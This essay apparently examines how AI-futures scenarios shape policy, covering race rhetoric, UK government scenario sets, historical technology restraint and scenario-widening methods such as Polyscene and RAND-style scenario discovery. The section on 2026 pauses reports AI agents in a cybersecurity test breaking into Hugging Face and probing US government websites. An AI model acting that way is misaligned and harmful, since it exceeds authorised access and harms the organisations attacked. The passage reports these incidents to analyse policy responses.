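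If winning alone were worth 12 instead of 8, the country would race at any value of *p*. The argument therefore depends on how much a country would gain by winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the same issue by asking whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* argues that advocates may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

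Some anecdotal evidence suggests that American rhetoric affects China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes the risks harder to debate in public.

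Several later publications repeat the warning that talk of a race could be self-fulfilling, including an anthology of essays described in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026). Their agreement counts for less than it seems to because the critics overlap. Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, also co-wrote the paper on which Transformer based much of its article. Some critics also accept that the competition is real. Verity Harding, who directs the project behind the anthology, calls competition between nations on AI inevitable and objects mainly to describing it as an arms race.

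The clearest sign that competition affects decisions is Anthropic's choice in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Those competitors include American companies, so a race could continue even if US policymakers never mentioned China.

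### A shared baseline for the British government

The UK scenarios can influence policy more directly. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes in the foreword to the 2026 set that she wants departments to use the scenarios as "a shared baseline for cross-government thinking on the future of AI". The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used the first set widely and that it is in regular demand.

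A shared baseline helps departments avoid conflicting plans. If the Treasury assumes that AI will replace many office workers while the education department assumes that it will not, their plans will conflict. But when every department tests its policies against the same five futures, they can all overlook the same possibility, such as an agreed halt to AI training. No department would then have a plan for it that the others could use.

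Wide use doesn't prove that scenarios influence policy, since a department can hold a scenario workshop and then keep its existing policy. The health department's decision to drop both slow-progress scenarios partly fits the critics' account, because officials used the set to decide which futures deserved attention. But the published set included those scenarios, and the department chose to leave them out.

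The Office's findings could also affect budgets. It expects AI to become the main source of continued productivity growth in the UK. If the Treasury built that growth into its spending plans, any later restriction on AI would create a budget shortfall. That would give ministers a new reason to oppose restrictions, even if nobody had made a case against them.

Critics also disagree about which path governments favour. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a magazine essay, complains that attention, money and regulation are shifting towards hypothetical superintelligence while existing AI harms people. Yet Oldenburg and Papyshev say that research on present harms has informed the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for high-risk uses of AI. So at least one major government has not shifted its regulation towards superintelligence.

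### The scenario writers' replies

The simplest reply is that the scenarios cover a narrow range of futures because the evidence supports only a narrow range. Planners need not give equal space to a future with little support. This reply is strongest on near-term capability, where AI passed the OECD's lowest scenario for software within months.

Past predictions give reason for caution about forecasts of both accelerating and levelling-off progress. Fisher and Severini recall that the historian Henry Adams, writing in the early twentieth century, used the growth of coal production to predict that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of such predictions, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use and expected it to stop at around 72 per cent. In the US it has reached about 92 per cent and is still rising.

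The evidence also depends partly on past investment. If 95 of 100 research teams work on general-purpose models and five on specialised systems, and all are equally productive, general-purpose models will account for about 95 per cent of the advances. A scenario writer who extrapolates from those advances will correctly conclude that general-purpose AI is the path with momentum, but will not learn what specialised AI could do with the same support.

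A second reply is that a forecast can lead people to prevent what it describes. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of an AI disaster is 40 per cent without new safety rules and 10 per cent with them, and that governments have a 20 per cent chance of adopting the rules. The overall risk is 34 per cent. If a frightening scenario raises the chance of new rules to 60 per cent, the risk falls to 22 per cent. The *AI 2027* team hopes for a similar effect, since its members call for a pause and an international agreement.

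The same scenario can also lead people to support opposing policies. A safety official who reads about a race to superintelligence may want a treaty, while a defence official may want a bigger budget. Between 2021 and 2024, while defence companies were warning about China, the Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million to $1.8 billion. It would therefore be misleading to count the warnings that led to restraint but not those that led to acceleration.

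### Technologies that people have held back

If nobody had ever restrained a promising technology, scenario writers would have a good reason to leave restraint out. But people have done so several times:

- In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year, they agreed to resume under safety rules.
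- In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner, after disputes over its cost, noise and effect on the environment.
- In 1972 governments agreed a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme.
- Many countries prohibit making babies from genetically edited embryos. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had done it, other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

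In a useful image that Jedlička takes from the historian Alex Roland's *War and Technology*, an invention opens a door, but people still decide whether to go through it. The examples also show that restraint can be temporary, as with DNA research, or incomplete, as with biological weapons.

There are good reasons to think AI would be harder to hold back than DNA experiments were. AI is useful to almost every industry and to armies, whereas few companies lost much when scientists paused their DNA experiments. Anyone with a copy of a trained model can make more copies cheaply. It may also take only one developer to break a halt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* refers to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of ignoring a halt, the chance that at least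 one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

With only three developers, the chance falls to 27 per cent. Frontier AI may be closer to this case, because training the largest models takes enormous numbers of chips in data centres that are hard to hide, whereas an illegal biological laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building. This difference would shrink if developers learned to train equally capable models with far less computing power.

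### The pauses of 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 tested the claims of both the critics and the scenario writers. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* that OpenAI had paused training again after its agents probed US government websites.

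None of the UK's five scenarios, published in June, includes a deliberate slowdown. Within three months, two leading companies had slowed down, at least briefly. Scenario writers can fairly answer that a pause of a few weeks hardly affects where AI will be in 2030. OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, between its two pauses.

The pauses also weaken the critics' case, because the people most exposed to AI scenarios would have been unlikely to choose a slowdown if those scenarios had made one unthinkable. On 12 September Amodei went further and published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Amodei and Altman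 wrote the two essays in which Barkett found no slower futures, so an author can evidently leave a future out of an essay and still argue for it two years later.

Barkett could reply that the companies would still be in charge. They would develop the same kind of AI more slowly and help decide the pace. The slowdown would give society time to prepare, but it would not fund specialised systems or let the public choose a different goal.

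The evidence that warnings are self-defeating is mixed. The companies stopped after their own systems had misbehaved, so the incidents probably mattered more than any scenario. Governments were harder to persuade. In late September, after the industry's leaders had called for caution, Trump said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. That week he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force.

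Trump's refusal fits the critics' fear that governments will not seriously consider restraint. But it does not show that scenarios caused the refusal, because a president who wants economic growth and military strength has other reasons to oppose a slowdown.

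## Methods for widening a range of scenarios

Planners who notice that a set of AI scenarios has no deliberate slowdown can add one. It is harder to find a future that nobody on the team has thought of, or one that the team's method keeps removing. Some techniques use a computer to search more futures than a workshop has time to consider. Others change the questions planners ask, or bring in different people to answer them.

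### Polyscene's search for different endings

A workshop usually writes three to five stories, so most possible futures get no attention. Abdelwahed and colleagues try to correct this with Polyscene, a program that searches for stories automatically. Ordinary planning software searches for a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Polyscene instead searches for every different ending that a limited number of events can produce, and returns one story for each.

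The analyst has to supply:

- the starting situation, such as which countries are hostile to each other
- the events that can happen, what each one requires and what it changes
- the actors and what each of them wants
- the organisation's concerns, at least one of which must have changed by the end of a story
- the drivers, which are the factors whose final values distinguish one ending from another
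- the ending the organisation already expects
- the maximum number of events.

The program rejects stories that make no sense. For example, actors can act only to get something they want, to respond to someone else or to prepare for one of these.

Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate the method with a simplified version of Shell's oil exercise. The two drivers are whether the oil producers stay united and whether war breaks out in the Middle East, which gives four possible endings. When scenarios are limited to three events, Polyscene finds two of these endings. In one, war breaks out, the US resupplies Israel and the producers impose an embargo. In the other, the producers split and the importing economy grows. The program leaves out war with divided producers because it would take four events, and peace with united producers because Shell already expected it.

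Unlike cross-impact balance analysis, Polyscene shows how the world reaches each ending. But it counts two stories as different only if their drivers end with different values. If an analyst used it for AI and the only driver was whether training continues, an international halt and a technical dead end would count as the same future. The OECD's scenarios have the same problem.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tested Polyscene on past events, starting from 1 January 2021. One test covered wars between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the US. These six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of wars. With up to five events, Polyscene found eight combinations, involving five of the pairs. By 1 January 2026, three of those five pairs had fought each other, and none of the other ten had.

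Five pairs picked at random would have included all three wars only about 2 per cent of the time. But much of this success came from the starting data, since the program's records for January 2021 already listed seven pairs as tense or hostile, including the three that went to war. Polyscene therefore achieved something more modest, narrowing seven candidates to five without dropping any of the three. The researchers also built the model after the wars had happened, and they present the comparison as an illustration rather than a standalone test.

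The scenarios' endings were more accurate than the events leading up to them. In the scenario that ends in war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine asks Iran for help against Russia. In reality, Iran supplied Russia with drones.

Polyscene can also narrow the range of scenarios in a new way. All eight of its stories contain a war, because the organisation expected a peaceful ending and the program removes whatever the organisation expects. A reader who didn't know this rule could conclude that war was inevitable. Analysts can switch the rule off, and they would need to do so for AI. Otherwise, if the organisation expected AI to keep improving, the program would return only futures in which AI stops improving.

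The limit on events also excludes some outcomes. None of the eight stories has the Russia-Ukraine war and a war between Iran and the US happening at the same time, as they did in June 2025. That combination appears only when the limit is raised to seven events. In a second test, on shipping, Polyscene missed the factory stoppages that followed attacks in the Red Sea, because a stoppage took more than five events in the model. It also could not show shippers moving cargo across Panama by rail, because nobody had included a railway.

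The test did not cover AI, involve any users or compare the program with a workshop. An analyst who applied the program to AI would have to decide what governments want. If the analyst assumed that none of them wanted safety, the program might reject a treaty to halt training as senseless. In the paper's Shell example, the program would likewise reject the embargo story if the producers' wish for an embargo were left out.

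### Finding the futures in which a policy fails

Planners often choose scenarios because they seem interesting or varied, as the UK's experts did when they voted. In scenario discovery, planners instead select futures in which a particular policy would fail, whether or not those futures seem interesting.

The technique is part of robust decision making, a method developed at RAND. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends it for cases where planners cannot rely on a best estimate of the future. The aim is to find a policy that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across many futures. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) warns that searching for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

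Widening a range of scenarios requires a different use of computer models. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) describes Steven Bankes's distinction between consolidative and exploratory modelling. A consolidative model combines established knowledge into one credible substitute for the real system. In exploratory modelling, researchers accept that many models are plausible and examine how their conclusions differ.

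Scenario discovery has five steps:

1. Choose a policy and define what would count as failure.
2. List the uncertain factors and a range of values for each.
3. Run a simulation many times with different combinations of values.
4. Mark every run in which the policy fails.
5. Find a simple set of conditions that describes most of the failures and few of the successes.

These conditions define a region, or "box", in the space of possible futures, and this region becomes the scenario. Analysts often find it with PRIM, an algorithm explained in the documentation for TMIP-EMAT, a transport-planning tool. PRIM starts with all the runs and tests cutting a thin slice off the range of each factor. It keeps the cut that most raises the share of failures among the remaining runs, then repeats.

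Two measures show how well a region describes the failures:

Coverage = failures inside the region / all failures

Density = failures inside the region / all runs inside the region

Suppose analysts simulate a retraining programme for workers who lose their jobs to AI. They run the model 1,000 times, and the programme fails in 200 runs. These invented results compare three ways of describing the failures:

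| Region | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Fast job losses and slow retraining | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Fast job losses, slow retraining and a recession | 60 | 60 | 30% | 100% |

The middle row is probably the most useful. It shows officials that fast job losses combined with slow retraining are a concern, although it leaves out 50 failures with other causes. The last row contains no successes, but it leaves out 140 failures.

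The density of 83 per cent depends on how the analysts sampled the runs, so it is not the chance that the programme will fail in such a future. If they sampled every combination equally often, unlikely combinations count as much as likely ones.

A region also has to be easy to understand. In an example from EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, 89 of 882 runs are of interest. The algorithm finds a region with 100 per cent density and 51 per cent coverage, but describing it takes limits on six factors, more than most ministers would remember. Uncertain Futures' *scenario discovery*, a guide to the technique, recommends checking whether the same region appears in different samples of the runs, and whether the algorithm could have chosen any of its limits by chance.

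Officials can then change the policy and test it again. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019) describes how seven American states used the method to look for ways to make the Colorado River Basin less vulnerable to water shortages. In an early study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, RAND researchers generated 1,611 futures that all matched economic history from 1950 to 2000, yet emissions in those futures differed by up to a factor of ten by the middle of this century.

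### Simulations of AI policy

A limited search found no study that used scenario discovery to find where an AI policy fails. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance and argues that regulators could use it to test rules before adopting them.

Some researchers have started to build scenario tools with large language models. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses generative AI to rewrite and evaluate large numbers of scenarios, which would otherwise have been too expensive. *WhatIf* (2026) presents a simulation, populated by language-model agents, that several people can explore and discuss together while it runs.

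Even a large set of scenarios written by one AI model may cover a narrow range, with many versions of a few familiar stories. *The Workflow as Medium* (Ackerman, 2025) cites research finding that generative AI can make individuals more creative while making their work more alike.

Simulations of AI policy are also hard to check. Water planners can compare their models with decades of river records, but nobody has a similar record of how governments respond when AI takes over AI research. Scenario discovery might correctly identify the conditions under which a policy fails in the model and still reveal little about the real world.

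### Dator's four types of future

A set can contain many scenarios that are all variations on one story. The futures researcher Jim Dator proposed four broad types of future that planners can use to check for this. As Ackerman summarises them, they are:

- Growth: society continues to expand.
- Collapse: society breaks down.
- Discipline: society accepts control in the face of scarcity.
- Transformation: people's values change fundamentally.

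A planner sorts the existing scenarios into these types and writes a new one for any type that is missing. The UK's 2026 set most clearly lacks a discipline scenario, since neither regulation nor public backlash prevents AI from spreading in any of its five futures.

*60+ Possible Futures*, a list published on an online forum, is much broader. It now has 73 entries, 51 with AGI and 22 without. It includes all four types, although sorting the entries requires some judgement. Eleven entries end in human extinction, an extreme form of collapse. A treaty limiting computing power and a worldwide surveillance system are both forms of discipline. Many of the AGI entries are transformations, including one in which people connect their brains to form a single superintelligent mind.

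Ordinary growth is the least common type. It appears mainly in entries where AGI proves too difficult, too expensive or impossible, and in a few where AI is useful but limited or develops slowly. Adding more futures in which AI makes people richer while their institutions stay much the same could improve the list.

A set of scenarios can include all four of Dator's types and still assume the same technology in each. General-purpose AI could drive the growth, cause the collapse, make discipline necessary and transform people's values. The types help planners consider different kinds of society, but planners would have to consider different kinds of AI separately.

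### Working backwards from a goal

Scenarios that start from present trends tend to leave out futures that nobody has begun to build. Planners can correct this by describing a future they want and working backward to the present, asking at each step what would have to happen just before. *AI 2040*, written as a recommendation, has a similar purpose.

For example, a health ministry might want every hospital to use specialised AI for diagnosis by 2040, without needing general-purpose agents. It could work backwards from that date to find out when to start. If collecting the data took three years, clinical trials four, approval two and introducing the systems five (all invented figures), the work would take 14 years and have to start in 2026. A forecast based on current investment might leave this future out, and so not show how soon the work would have to start.

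The exercise does not show that the goal is likely or desirable. Planners can easily assume that each step will succeed because the next one depends on it. They should therefore also work forwards from the first step and ask who might block it. They need to decide whose goal to start from, too, since a hospital, a patient and an AI company may want different futures.

### People outside the usual expert groups

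Experts with similar training may all overlook the same factor. If each of ten people has a 20 per cent chance of thinking of it, and their ideas are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If they all think alike, the chance stays at 20 per cent.

To benefit from this, planners have to involve other people before they choose the critical uncertainties. In the UK exercise, members of the public saw the scenarios only after the Office had decided which factors would vary. A nurse or a warehouse worker asked at the start might have suggested a different factor, such as whether employees can refuse to work with an AI system.

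An open invitation to suggest scenarios can widen a list, but it doesn't guarantee variety. *60+ Possible Futures* credits its readers with three of its entries, including one in which an AGI adopts a major religion, but these readers already read and commented on an AI forum.

Ackerman tries to reach a wider audience with two graphic novellas about AI, one set in a smart city and the other about voting. Each story splits into two possible futures. Comics may be easier to discuss than a technical report, but Ackerman has not yet tested how readers respond to them. Readers can also choose only between the futures that Ackerman drew.

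### The costs of a wider range

The most obvious drawback of adding scenarios is that testing a policy takes longer. If a department needs half a day per scenario, it can test a policy against the UK's five in two and a half days. The 73 entries in *60+ Possible Futures* would take more than seven working weeks. Busy officials would probably use only a few, and might choose the familiar ones.

A long list can also distort judgements of likelihood. *60+ Possible Futures* accepts any sufficiently different future with at least a 0.01 per cent chance, and gives no probabilities for its 73 entries. A reader who treated them all as equally likely would put the chance of AGI at 51/73, or 70 per cent. That figure reflects how many AGI stories people have thought of. For instance, two entries describe the same disaster and differ only in whether the AI is conscious.

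Adding one unlikely future can even change which policy seems best. These invented scores show how well three approaches to regulating AI would work in three futures:

| Policy | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Sudden disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Adjustable rules | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Strict rules | 4 | 9 | 9 |

A planner can look for a robust policy by calculating regret, the gap between a policy's score and the best score available in the same future, and choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret. If the set of scenarios contains only slow and rapid progress, the maximum regret is 7 for light rules, 2 for adjustable rules and 6 for strict rules, so the planner chooses adjustable rules. Adding the sudden disaster changes the figures to 9, 8 and 6, so the planner chooses strict rules instead.

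This calculation leaves out how likely the disaster is. If slow and rapid progress are equally likely, strict rules have a better average score than adjustable rules only when the chance of disaster is above one in nine (about 11 per cent). A planner who thinks the chance is 1 per cent has good reason to describe the disaster but not to base the policy on it.

Planners may also add a weak scenario for balance. Like a Marlins victory in the baseball experiment, a future that readers don't believe does little to change their confidence in the others. If planners can't describe a slowdown or a world of specialised AI convincingly, they should spend more time on it or explain why they left it out.

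There is little direct evidence that a wider set of scenarios leads to better decisions. Abdelwahed and colleagues say the evidence that scenario planning counters bias is mixed. The Colorado project shows that governments will use robust decision making, but it doesn't show that they chose better than they would have without it. Transport experts came to prefer more flexible investments after working with several scenarios, which is encouraging, but flexibility costs money and isn't always worth it.

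To test whether a wider range of scenarios leads to better plans, researchers could randomly give planning teams either a narrow or a wide set of AI scenarios, then score each team's plans against what has happened by 2030.
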